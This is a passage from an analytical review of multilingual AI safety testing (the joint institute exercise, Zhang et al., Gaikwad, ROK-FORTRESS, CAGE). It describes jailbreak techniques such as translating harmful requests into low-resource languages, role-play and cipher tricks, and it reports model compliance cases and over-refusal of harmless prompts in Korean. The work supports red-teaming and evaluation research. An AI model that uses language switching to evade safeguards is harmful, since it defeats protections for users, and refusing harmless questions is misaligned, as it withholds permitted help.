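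These aims are reasonable, but they make each test slower and more expensive. A developer could use a set of refusal prompts in Hindi to find out that its safeguards fail in that language, even if nobody has yet measured how much the answers would help anyone. Postponing the refusal test until the uplift study is ready would be a mistake.

Since nobody can test thousands of languages in full, the Forum proposes three tiers of coverage:

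| Tier | Languages | What they would get |
|---|---|---|
| First | A set of high-priority languages | Full capability coverage |
| Second | Additional languages | Basic capability coverage |
| Third | Low-resource languages | A minimum safety floor and targeted research funding |

Developers would choose the first group of languages by number of speakers, the presence of people who might pose a threat, available resources, and variety in scripts and language families. The brief doesn't list the languages in any tier or give the number of items each would need.

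The main difficulty is that languages with little data would get the least testing, although their safeguards may be the weakest. The Forum partly addresses this by recommending that tests of deliberate attacks cover more languages, since an attacker can use a language that few ordinary users speak. An attacker who can translate both the request and the answer would do best to use the language in which the model refuses least.

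It is also risky to assume that results in one language apply to similar languages. Ning and colleagues put Thai and Hungarian in the same medium-resource group. On LinguaSafe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a vulnerability score of 5.9 in Thai and 28.3 in Hungarian, where lower is safer. Half of that score comes from asking the model to pick out unsafe prompts from a list, so it isn't an attack success rate. Some of Claude's caution in Thai was over-refusal. Even so, a developer who tested only Thai would have had no warning about Hungarian. English was the safest language for just four of the nine models in the study, so testing only English would not reliably show a model's safest results either.

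The Forum's members are developers who would be testing their own models. They know from practice what such tests involve, but they also have an interest in how demanding the tests are and how much of the results they publish. The brief sets no deadline and commits no company to testing a particular language. It recommends publishing the methods and overall results but keeping the items private, with results separated by language and type of harm instead of combined into one score. It also suggests that national AI safety institutes bring together the native-speaking experts and store the sensitive items securely. An institute in Korea or Kenya could then test a model without relying on its developer to choose the questions, if the developer gave it access.

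## Telling an unsafe answer from a bad translation or a wrong grade

When a model scores worse in Korean than in English on a safety test, its safeguards may be weaker in Korean, the translator may have changed what the prompts ask for, or the grader may have misread the answers. A single score for each language isn't enough to tell these causes apart. The joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute gives some idea of how much each one contributes to the gap, because native speakers checked both the translations and the grades.

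### The joint exercise

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by institutes from eight countries and the European Union. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The paper labels the models Model A and Model B in its results, without identifying which is which.

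The institutes translated 699 English prompts from three existing sets, producing more than 6,000 translations. Of the English prompts, 251 test jailbreaking, 148 test privacy, and 100 each test intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. A typical jailbreaking prompt contains an instruction, such as to keep a password secret, followed by an attempt to make the model disobey.

None of the five categories covers biological or chemical weapons. As with XThreatBench, a broader category could contain a few such prompts, but the published results would not show them separately.

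On average across languages, people found 85.1% of Model A's answers acceptable and 73.7% of Model B's. Both models did slightly worse outside English, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15 points of the English result. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and those against intellectual property violations were the strongest in most languages. In Japanese, 63.7% of jailbreaking attempts succeeded against one model, compared with 26.3% in English. For the other model, 33% succeeded in Japanese and 23% in English.

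An average over all categories can hide such differences. The two models' overall scores in French were within about one point of their English scores, but in French they scored 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking and 6 to 8 points better on one set of privacy prompts.

### What translation did to the prompts

The institutes used both human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the translations. Translators left names, numbers and computer code unchanged. For Cantonese and Farsi, the institutes translated only part of the set and left out the jailbreaking prompts, so the overall results for those languages are not comparable with those for the other languages.

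Even checked translations sometimes changed the request. One English prompt asked for help forging handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds harmless. If a model helps with the Malay request, its safeguards have not necessarily failed. Another prompt asked for a copyrighted poem by T. S. Eliot, but the Cantonese annotator judged answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired, so the request was legal. Some Telugu prompts were translated from Japanese to English and then to Telugu, and either step could introduce errors.

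A model can also misunderstand a good translation. One French prompt told the model to avoid a subject and then asked about it in a simple cipher. The model decoded the cipher wrongly and produced an unrelated question, which counted as an acceptable answer. Annotators marked many answers to Telugu prompts harmless because the answers were unrelated to the prompt. More than three quarters of one model's answers to these prompts were in English, so its Telugu score mostly reflects English text.

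When an English answer and its counterpart in another language received different grades, the answers themselves differed in more than 80% of cases. Vij and colleagues take this as an encouraging sign that the human graders were fairly consistent. But it doesn't show that the safeguards caused the differences. The Telugu annotator thought most of them arose because the model had misunderstood the prompt.

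### Where people and the model judge disagreed

A third model, which the institutes do not name, graded every answer, and people then graded the answers too. The model and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. They disagreed on between 6% and 9% of the answers in Farsi, French and Korean, and on 5% or less in the other four languages, including Kiswahili. Kiswahili has much less training text than Japanese or Mandarin, so the amount of text does not predict how well a model will grade answers.

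The judge's most common mistake was to accept answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. It also missed some obvious failures. In one French test, a model had to keep a password secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012", which was the password. The judge graded the reply as keeping the secret.

The Japanese results show how much such mistakes can matter. Japan's institute compared the judge's verdicts with people's on 400 answers from each model:

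| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Number of these the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers the judge wrongly flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Unacceptable rate according to people | 20.3% | 7.5% |
| Unacceptable rate according to the judge | 10.3% | 2.8% |

The judge missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable answers overall. Japan's institute considers it promising as a screening tool because it raised no false alarms, but the purpose of screening is to find the answers that people should look at.

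Human grades have problems too. Most languages had only a few annotators, and Farsi and Telugu had one each. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The annotators could also see the judge's verdict before giving their own. If this made them more likely to agree with it, the true disagreement rates are higher than the published ones.

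### How a judge's mistakes change the ranking of languages

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of requests in both English and Korean. In both languages, the judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers. It catches 90% of the harmful answers in English but only 70% in Korean. The rate it reports is:

reported rate = (share harmful × share caught) + (share harmless × false alarm rate)

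This gives 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22% for English and 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 18% for Korean. The model is equally unsafe in both languages, but Korean appears safer because the judge is worse at Korean.

A researcher who knows how often the judge errs in each language can correct for this:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (share caught − false alarm rate)

In Korean, that is (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 20%. To find the error rates, people have to grade a fairly large sample of answers in every language. If they grade 300 Korean answers, only about 60 will be harmful, so if the measured catch rate is 70%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 82%. The corrected rate would then lie between about 17% and 25%, even if the researcher knew the other figures exactly.

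False alarms matter more when a model is very safe. If only 1% of a model's answers are harmful, the judge in the English example would flag 5.9% of them all, most of them harmless. A difference of a few percentage points between two languages could then come entirely from false alarms.

### Cyber tests in Japanese and Korean

The institutes also tested whether a model's hacking skill depends on the language of its instructions. Such tests of a dangerous capability outside English are rare, since most multilingual safety tests check only whether a model refuses. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes running Mistral Large on two sets of cybersecurity tests, which Japan and South Korea had translated.

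One of the two test sets was Cybench, which has 40 hacking exercises. The UK's institute ran each exercise ten times in English and ten times in Korean, for 800 attempts, and Japan's institute compared results in Japanese and English. The other set was a private French set of 13,000 prompts, which the UK's institute also ran ten times, for 130,000 attempts.

The statement gives no scores by language, so it doesn't show whether Mistral Large was worse at hacking in Korean. The comparison would also have been less precise than the number of attempts suggests, because ten attempts at the same exercise are not independent tests. With 40 exercises, solving two fewer in Korean would lower the score by five percentage points.

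Hacking exercises avoid much of the grading problem. The model typically has to find a hidden piece of text, and a program can check whether it has found it, whatever language the exercise is in. WMDP's multiple-choice questions have the same advantage. Researchers who translate either kind of test still have to check the translations, but they don't need a judge that can tell a warning from a refusal in Japanese.

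In the version of the statement on Singapore's website, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes lists chemical and biological capabilities among the areas where tests need to work across languages. Its next joint exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), tested in nine languages whether models acting as agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, and a separate part covered cybersecurity. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later exercise. The institutes have shown that they can run the same test in many countries, but they have not published one on biological or chemical weapons.

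### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

People can check a few hundred answers by hand, but not the nearly two million collected for *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of the same problem. The study used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that can work out how able each pupil is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It treated language models as the pupils, harmful requests as the questions, and safe answers as right answers.

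The researchers model the probability of a safe answer as:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

| Symbol | Depends on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model | How safe the model is in English |
| δ | Model and language | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| β | Prompt | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
| γ | Language | How much harder prompts are in this language for all models |
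| τ | Prompt and language | How much harder this prompt is in this language, beyond γ |
| α | Prompt | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. Suppose a model has θ = 2, and a prompt has β = 0 and α = 1. In English, the model answers safely with probability σ(2), or 88%. In Swahili, suppose the model is a little less safe (δ = −0.5) and all prompts are a little harder (γ = 0.5). The probability falls to σ(1), or 73%. If this prompt also has τ = 3 in Swahili, the probability falls to σ(−2), or 12%. An attack success rate would show that the model did worse on this prompt, but not that most of the fall was specific to this prompt in Swahili.

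The method separates these effects by comparing models and prompts. If one model does unusually badly in Swahili, δ changes. If every model does badly on one Swahili prompt, τ changes. If every model does badly on most Swahili prompts, γ changes.

A judge that often misses harmful answers in Swahili would make every model look safer in that language, and the formula would treat the difference as a property of Swahili. A translator who softened every request would have a similar effect. Item response theory can therefore find a single bad translation much more easily than an error that affects a whole language.

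To keep the scales for different languages comparable, Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages and assumed that their τ was close to zero. They tested this method on simulated data. When translation had made half of the prompts harder and none easier, 60% of the chosen prompts were affected ones, which is worse than choosing at random. With a mix of harder and easier prompts like that in their real data, the share was 27%.

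The formula also assumes that α is the same in every language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. They tested about 100 models on translated maths and general-knowledge questions and fitted a separate item response model for each language. On the maths questions, the average correlation between two languages was about 0.50 for difficulty but only 0.10 for how sharply a question separated strong models from weak ones. Dhar and colleagues did not test refusals, but if harmful requests behave in the same way, some of what Zhang and colleagues attribute to τ may be a change in α.

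### Models that were less safe in English

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages. The models were GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, mostly smaller and cheaper versions. Most were run at four randomness settings, which gave 61 combinations of model and setting, and each combination answered every prompt ten times. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the answers. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%.

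English had the most unsafe answers in 22 of the 61 combinations: all 16 Grok combinations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. These cover only six different models, four of them Grok. GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would suggest.

A safe answer in Bengali could just mean that the model did not understand the question. Zhang and colleagues therefore had another model look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's answers and recalculated the rates without them, also leaving out requests that xAI's systems had blocked:

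| Language | Unsafe answers, before correction | Unsafe answers, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% |

Incomprehension clearly does not explain the gap, and grading errors probably don't either. If Grok were as unsafe in Bengali as in English, GPT-5.2 would have to miss more than 40% of the harmful Bengali answers while catching all the English ones. The Japanese judge in the joint exercise was that bad, but Zhang and colleagues read 300 answers from the models that did worst in English and found that the grades were correct. The English answers gave detailed help, while the corresponding answers in low-resource languages were short refusals.

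Another possibility is that requests written in English lose some of their force in translation. To check, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on part of XSafety. English was again the worst language for 22 combinations, this time out of 53. Wang and colleagues had translated XSafety with Google Translate, while native translators had translated MultiJail, so the pattern probably does not come from how one set was translated. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a translation problem would affect all models, not just some families. However, eight Grok combinations no longer did worst in English, while eight GPT combinations now did. It therefore seems reliable that some models are less safe in English, but which models they are depends partly on the test.

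Nobody has explained why this happens, but it is consistent with the results of LinguaSafe, where English was the safest language for fewer than half of the models.

### What makes a prompt harder in one language

Some of the largest values of τ come from bad translations. Native speakers rated all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts and found noticeable problems in 106 (11%), although MultiJail's creators had described the prompts as native translations. In Bengali, a question about starting a car without its key became one about warming up a car. When a translation removes the harmful part of a request, a model may reasonably answer it, but a judge may still count the answer as unsafe.

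Zhang and colleagues conclude that translation quality is a minor factor because it explains only about 1% of the variation in τ. That is probably right for the average prompt. But native speakers rated almost nine in ten translations good or excellent, so translation quality varied too little to explain much of the variation in τ. A poor translation can still have a large effect on an individual prompt.

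The result for theft depends mostly on one prompt, the question about the car, and shows how much a single prompt can distort a result. Zhang and colleagues report that, among the 100 largest values of τ, theft has the highest average of any common category, at 4.02 across 18 combinations of prompt and language. At least eight of those 18 are this question in different languages. Without those eight, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, near the bottom of the list. Native speakers confirmed the bad translation only in Bengali and, less severely, in Chinese, so the other versions may reflect real failures.

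MultiJail also has a weapons category, with some prompts on biology and chemistry. A Swahili question about a biological agent and a Chinese question about household poisons have two of the 15 largest values of τ, meaning that the models answered them much less safely than their English results would predict. This is direct evidence that a safeguard against such requests can fail in one language, but two prompts are too few to show how often this happens, and no native speaker checked the Swahili translation. Across the weapons category, about 11% of answers were unsafe.

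Native speakers also looked at 30 prompts that had excellent translations but very large values of τ. They thought cultural differences might explain the large values for 12 of them. Some of the 12 used American terms, such as the FBI or Social Security numbers, which transcreation would replace. Others sounded more polite or less threatening in translation.

Judges also disagreed more often on the prompts with the most extreme τ. When Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's verdicts with those of a Claude and a Gemini model, the verdicts differed on 17.7% of answers to the 100 most extreme combinations of prompt and language, and on 9.8% of the rest. Some of these extreme values may therefore come from grading errors.

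The three judge models agreed least in Javanese, with a kappa of 0.66, compared with 0.78 in English and 0.80 in Korean. Those differences are fairly small, but agreement does not show that the grades are correct. All three models could grade a harmful answer as safe because it begins with a warning.

The check against human grades is limited evidence that GPT-5.2 grades accurately. Two of the researchers graded 30 answers in each language and agreed perfectly with GPT-5.2 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili. However, they read these answers through Google Translate, and native speakers helped only with Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The samples are also small enough that one mistake can noticeably change the agreement score. If five of the 30 answers are unsafe and GPT-5.2 misses one, kappa falls from 1 to 0.87.

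### Whether other tests can stand in for a weapons test

Zhang and colleagues found that models that refuse one kind of harmful request more often than other models generally refuse other kinds more often too. If this holds for weapons, a general safety test in Hindi could give a rough idea of how a model would handle weapons requests in Hindi. The pattern was strong on MultiJail but only just met the researchers' threshold on XSafety. It also doesn't show how often a model refuses each kind of request. On AIR-BENCH Live, DeepSeek V3.2 was much less cautious about weapons than about other subjects, which a general score would not have shown.

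The method can also predict results in a language it has not seen. When Zhang and colleagues left out one language at a time, the method ranked a random safe answer above a random unsafe one 87.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for a prediction based only on each model's overall rate. Adding τ did not improve this figure, because τ is unknown for a language with no data. A developer could use the method to guess which requests are likely to get unsafe answers in Hausa, but it would miss the failures specific to Hausa, which are the main reason to test in that language.

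### From GPT-4 in 2023 to a small Llama test in 2026

The concern about low-resource languages goes back to 2023. Besides the XSafety results for ChatGPT, the best-known evidence is *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, by Yong, Menghini and Bach, which showed that translating harmful requests could get them past GPT-4's refusals. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) cites the paper's success rate of 79%. That figure describes a model from three years ago, so it is weak evidence of how often current models fail.

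Gaikwad wanted to know whether a gap still existed and ran a test on a laptop in about two hours. He translated 100 harmful requests by machine into five languages and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B. He then left out 25 requests for copyrighted text, because the model could not write song lyrics in Yoruba even when it tried. The results for the other 75 were as follows:

| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 | Rate |
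|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0% |
| Tagalog | 5 | 6.7% |
| Hindi | 7 | 9.3% |
| Yoruba | 7 | 9.3% |
| Swahili | 8 | 10.7% |
| Bengali | 8 | 10.7% |

Outside English, 35 of 375 answers (9.3%) were unsafe, compared with none in English. Gaikwad calculates that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 800 tests if the true rates were equal. The calculation assumes the 375 prompts are independent, but they are the same 75 requests in five languages. Still, the difference is hard to dismiss even in Bengali alone, where eight answers were unsafe. A gap that large from English would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000.

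The grading is the weak point, because Llama Guard 3 1B, a very small filter model, labelled all the answers and nobody who speaks the languages checked them. If it wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless answers outside English and none in English, a model that is equally safe in every language would get the same result. Gaikwad suggests treating the rates as a lower bound because properly localised prompts might work better, but they can't be a lower bound if some of the 35 flagged answers are false alarms.

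The zero in English also depends on the test. Banerjee and colleagues found that the same model gave harmful answers to 21% of the English prompts in XThreatBench. The fall from 79% to 9.3% does not measure how much safeguards have improved since 2023, because the two studies used different models, prompts and graders.

Gaikwad does not report results by subject, so his test provides no findings specific to weapons. It does show that looking for a gap in a new language takes little work. Native speakers could check the 35 flagged answers in an afternoon, although they would have to read all 450 to find any harmful answers that the filter missed.

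## ROK-FORTRESS: the same weapons requests in English and Korean

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate result for weapons in both English and Korean, which neither Gaikwad's test nor the joint exercise does. Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built the benchmark with the Korea AI Safety Institute and released it in May 2026. ROK stands for Republic of Korea.

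The benchmark has 1,235 tasks, and 389 of them concern CBRNE weapons: 107 chemical, 85 biological, 77 radiological or nuclear, and 120 explosive. The others cover political violence, crime, and leaks of sensitive military or infrastructure information.

### What a task contains

Lee and colleagues took 739 of the tasks from *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), an earlier English benchmark. According to Scale AI, FORTRESS has more than 1,010 prompts, 500 of them public, so at least 239 of the reused tasks came from its private set. Scale AI's experts wrote the other 496 tasks.

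Each task has an adversarial prompt, which is a harmful request that uses a trick such as role-play or disguised text. If baking bread were forbidden, the prompt might ask for a scene in which a baker teaches an apprentice to make a loaf. To test for over-refusal, each task also has a harmless prompt on the same topic that is close to what a model should refuse, such as a question about why bakeries open so early.

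The third part is a list of up to seven yes-or-no questions, about six on average, specific to that prompt. For the baker's scene, one question might be whether the answer gives the right oven temperature. Lee and colleagues dropped FORTRESS's questions about missing warnings, so putting a disclaimer above a harmful answer doesn't improve a model's score.

### Varying language and setting separately

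ROK-FORTRESS separates the effects of language and setting, which transcreation changes together. For the 670 tasks that mention a particular place, institution or event, it has all four combinations:

| | In English | In Korean |
|---|---|---|
| US setting | English request about a bakery in Ohio | Korean request about a bakery in Ohio |
| Korean setting | English request about a bakery in Busan | Korean request about a bakery in Busan |

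The other 565 tasks have no local references and need only an English and a Korean version. That makes 3,810 adversarial prompts in total.

Lee and colleagues calculate the language effect from the tasks without local references, as the English risk score minus the Korean one. They calculate the setting effect from the other tasks, averaging over the two languages:

setting effect = ½ × [(English, US − English, Korea) + (Korean, US − Korean, Korea)]

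Suppose a model scores 40 in English with a US setting, 34 in English with a Korean setting, 28 in Korean with a US setting and 25 in Korean with a Korean setting. The setting effect is the average of the 6-point drop in English and the 3-point drop in Korean, or 4.5 points. Switching from English to Korean lowers the score by 12 points in the US setting but by only 9 in the Korean setting, so the effects of the two changes partly overlap. A test that only translated the American prompts would measure only the 12-point drop.

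### The translators' work

Native Korean speakers with degrees in fields such as law, linguistics and science translated the tasks. They were not allowed to use AI tools to write prompts. If a task had local references, they replaced whatever tied it to the United States with a Korean equivalent of similar function and scale, translated the prompt, and then translated it back into English to check that the request was still the same.

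Back-translation would probably have caught the joint exercise's Malay prompt that asked for help copying handwriting instead of forging it. It is less likely to catch stilted Korean, which can translate back into good English, so reviewers also checked that each prompt read naturally. The translators did the back-translation themselves, and a translator who remembers the original may restore a meaning that the Korean has lost. The workflow also required back-translation only for tasks with local references. The tasks used to measure the main language effect were translated directly and reviewed.

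When a request contained disguised text, the translators decoded it, translated it and disguised it again using methods suited to Korean script, which groups letters into syllable blocks. The Korean version of a request therefore sometimes uses a different disguise from the English version.

### The tier-weighted risk score

Korean policy experts assigned each kind of harmful content a weight from 1 to 3. In the CBRNE tasks, naming a dangerous material has a weight of 1, explaining how to obtain it has a weight of 2, and explaining how to turn it into a weapon has a weight of 3. A refusal scores zero. Any other answer scores:

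risk = 100 × (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

If a task has three criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets the first and third scores 100 × (3 + 1) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 67. An answer that meets the first two scores 83, and one that meets the last two scores 50. Without weights, all three answers would score 67. A model's tier-weighted risk score is its average score over all tasks.

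The weights affect scores only within a task. An answer that meets every criterion scores 100 even if each criterion has weight 1, the same as a full set of instructions for making a weapon. A dangerous task therefore counts no more in the average than a mild one.

Lee and colleagues write that each criterion tests for "measurable uplift in harm", but the score measures harmful content in an answer. The judges see the prompt, the answer and the questions, but have no reference answer to check facts against. A judge could therefore easily mark a criterion as met even if an error in the answer would make its instructions fail. For leaks of military information, Lee and colleagues state that an answer counts if it appears to reveal something, whether or not the information is true.

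ROK-FORTRESS also did not compare the answers with what a person could find by searching in English or Korean, or test whether anyone could use them, so the score does not measure uplift. It is still more informative than a refusal rate, because a compliant answer with no specific information will usually score close to zero.

### How well the judges grade

Three models grade each answer by majority vote: OpenAI's o4-mini, HyperCLOVA X from the Korean company Naver, and Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. To choose them, Lee and colleagues had two people grade 1,489 criteria from 97 tasks. The two agreed on 94.0% of the criteria, a kappa of 0.874. The researchers then compared all 2,024 possible three-judge panels from 24 judge configurations with the human grades. The chosen panel had a kappa of 0.736, which may be slightly too high because the best of 2,024 panels on 97 tasks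 will have benefited from some luck.

The most accurate single judge, Claude Opus 4.5, graded only 77.4% of the sample because it refused the rest. GPT-4o's content filter caused the same problem in XThreatBench. The chosen panel graded everything, but its three members are also among the 14 models the benchmark tests, so each casts one of the three votes on its own answers.

Judges were least accurate on CBRNE. Lee and colleagues measure accuracy with F1, which combines the share of harmful items a judge flags with the share of flagged items that are harmful. A judge that flags 80% of harmful items and is right about 86% of the items it flags has an F1 of 0.83. The ten best single judges averaged 0.749 on CBRNE, compared with 0.865 on political violence, and the best of them reached 0.807 on CBRNE. Deciding whether a text explains a chemical process probably takes more expertise than deciding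 whether it helps plan a riot.

The judges also agreed less with human graders on translated Korean than on the original English. For o4-mini, kappa fell from 0.758 to 0.663. To check whether this made the models look safer in Korean than they are, Lee and colleagues recalculated the language effect from human grades. Risk was still lower in Korean for all five models in the sample, although the difference was statistically significant for only two. This is decent evidence that the drop is real, but about 20 tasks per model is too few to estimate its size well.

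Assigning criteria to kinds of harm was harder still. Two people agreed with a kappa of only 0.57, and the model that assigned the criteria for the whole benchmark agreed with their consensus at a kappa of 0.592. The weights are therefore fairly noisy, but the language effect remained when the researchers dropped them and counted whether an answer met any criterion.

### Lower risk in Korean

On the tasks without local references, 12 of the 14 models had a lower risk score in Korean than in English, all but Qwen3 and Gemini 3 Pro. When the prompts were in English, moving the scenario from the United States to Korea lowered the score for all 14. Lee and colleagues had expected the opposite, that Korean settings would get past safeguards designed around American examples.

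The table gives the average drop in points, with 95% intervals:

| Subject | Tasks | Language effect | Setting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRNE | 389 | 7.9 (6.4–9.3) | 5.1 (3.6–6.6) |
| Political violence | 370 | 11.2 (9.3–13.0) | 5.1 (3.8–6.4) |
| Crime | 382 | 12.8 (11.2–14.3) | 4.1 (2.7–5.5) |
| Information leakage | 94 | 12.9 (9.5–16.1) | 3.3 (0.7–5.8) |
| All | 1,235 | 10.2 (9.3–11.1) | 4.5 (3.8–5.2) |

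Language has its smallest effect on CBRNE tasks. Its effect there is about one and a half times that of setting, compared with more than twice for all subjects together. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the CBRNE language effect comes from giving the same 215 tasks to 14 models. The figure also combines all CBRNE subjects, and almost a third of the tasks are about explosives, so it isn't a result for biology or chemistry alone.

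Overall risk scores varied widely between models, from 6 to 51, with Anthropic's Claude models the lowest. The language effect averaged 4.0 points for closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, and 13.7 for open ones. Mistral Large 3 scored 28 points lower in Korean than in English. K-EXAONE, from the Korean company LG, had the largest setting effect, 12 points, so Korean references can evidently affect even a Korean model's score.

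For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, switching to Korean lowered the score about 7 points less when the setting was also Korean. One possible reason is that the language and the setting both signal "Korea" to the model, so the second signal adds less. For the other 12 models, the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models.

Models were sometimes safer in Korean and sometimes safer in English. Lee and colleagues examined 1,048 cases in which the same model answered safely in one language and unsafely in the other. The model complied in English and refused in Korean in 711 of them, and did the reverse in 336. Changing the setting from the United States to Korea also had mixed effects. Claude Opus 4.5 gave detailed help with obtaining an illegal gun in Dallas but refused the same request about Incheon. Llama 4 Maverick refused to plan a smuggling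 route from Mexico to the United States but planned one from China to Korea.

### Plain requests

The adversarial prompts contain tricks, which might work less well in translation. To measure this effect, Lee and colleagues reduced every prompt to a plain request of one or two sentences. A model wrote the short versions, people reviewed them, and translators prepared the same combinations of language and setting as before. A novice is probably more likely to type a plain request than a polished adversarial prompt.

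The models answered only 9.6% of the plain requests on average. The language effect shrank to 0.9 points, but this average conceals effects that cancel out:

| Models | English minus Korean, in points |
|---|---|
| Five closed models | +4.5 |
| Five open models from outside Korea | −6.0 |
| HyperCLOVA X | +15.0 |
| Kanana 2 | +7.1 |
| K-EXAONE and Solar Open | close to zero |
| All 14 | +0.9 |

Closed models answered fewer plain requests in Korean than in English, while the five open models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Llama 4, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3) answered more in Korean. A difference of six points is large when there are so few answers overall. An English-only test would understate how often the open models answer requests in Korean.

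The fall from about 10 points to 0.9 exaggerates the effect of removing the tricks, because the measurement also changed. Lee and colleagues scored the plain requests by compliance, the share a model did not refuse, rather than by the risk score. Their classifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro, counted any answer on the subject as compliance, even a vague one with caveats, much as BioTIER does. The −6.0 therefore shows that open models are more willing to answer in Korean, but not that their answers contain more harmful detail.

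These figures also cover all four subjects together, with no separate result for CBRNE.

### Tricks tuned to English or caution in Korean

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower risk in Korean. The first is that the experts who wrote the prompts tuned them to English. They tested them on American models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and revised them until they worked. The wording, pace and cultural references that made a prompt succeed may be lost in translation.

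The open models provide the best evidence for this. They were safer in Korean than in English when the prompts contained tricks, and more compliant when they didn't. If Korean itself had made them cautious, they should have refused more of the plain requests too. The change in scoring weakens the comparison, but the reversal is hard to attribute to scoring alone.

The Korean scores measure how well attacks work after an English speaker has polished them and someone has translated them. They may not predict the success of an attacker who works in Korean, who would try prompts in Korean and keep the ones that succeed. No one has measured how well that would work on these tasks. To test whether tuning is the main cause of the difference between the English and Korean scores, Korean experts could write and tune a new set of prompts in Korean, which translators would then put into English. If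 it is, those prompts should be less effective in English.

The second explanation for the lower risk score in Korean is that models are more cautious in that language. The refusal rate for adversarial prompts was about seven percentage points higher in Korean than in English, for both open and closed models. Models also refused the harmless counterparts more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often, so this caution may also leave a Korean student without an answer to an ordinary chemistry question.

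Closed models fit this account better than open ones. Their language effect was 4.0 points with the tricks and 4.5 without them, so the tricks seem to make little difference, although the two figures use different measures. HyperCLOVA X, an open model, was also much less compliant in Korean on plain requests, so whether a model is open does not fully predict the pattern.

Refusals do not explain the whole drop. When Lee and colleagues counted only the adversarial prompts that a model had answered, 12 of the 14 models still produced significantly less harmful content in Korean. The adversarial prompts may have only partly worked, since a model might follow the story but leave out the details. The models may also have less knowledge in Korean, or write less complete technical answers. The lower score would then reflect weaker ability and could disappear as models improve.

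Length is a poor guide to how much the answers contain in each language. The Korean answers had about half as many characters as the English ones but more tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Each Korean character represents a whole syllable, so an answer with fewer characters may contain just as much.

The over-refusal results also contradict Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the Korean models "consistently achieve favorable safety–utility trade-offs". In the appendix, they report that Solar Open refused about 19% of the harmless prompts, the highest share of any model, and they put HyperCLOVA X, Kanana 2 and K-EXAONE in the group with high risk and few wrong refusals. None of the 14 models combined a risk score below 15 with an over-refusal rate below 2%.

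### Two Korean studies that point the other way

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) reported in *CAGE* that Korean prompts with local detail were more likely to get harmful answers. CAGE is a way to rewrite English test prompts for another country. It breaks a harmful request into parts, such as the act, the target and the method, and a model then fills them with material from Korean laws, court decisions, news and online forums. Weapons are one of 53 types of harm, and the paper reports no separate results for biology or chemistry.

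The table gives attack success rates in per cent for prompts without added tricks:

| Model | Detailed English, US setting | Direct Korean translation | Detailed Korean, Korean setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6 | 28.2 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.9 | 14.6 | 20.1 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 21.9 | 11.9 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | – | 14.6 | 25.3 |

Llama gave harmful answers five times as often to the detailed Korean prompts as to the detailed English ones. Kim, Lim and colleagues call this gap the effect of culture and attribute it to Llama's poor knowledge of Korea, since EXAONE, which LG built for Korean, hardly changed. But the prompts differ in language as well as setting. Llama might give harmful answers just as often to Korean prompts set in the United States, and EXAONE's stability would also be consistent with an effect of language. ROK-FORTRESS includes the two combinations missing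 from this comparison, an English prompt set in Korea and a Korean prompt set in the United States.

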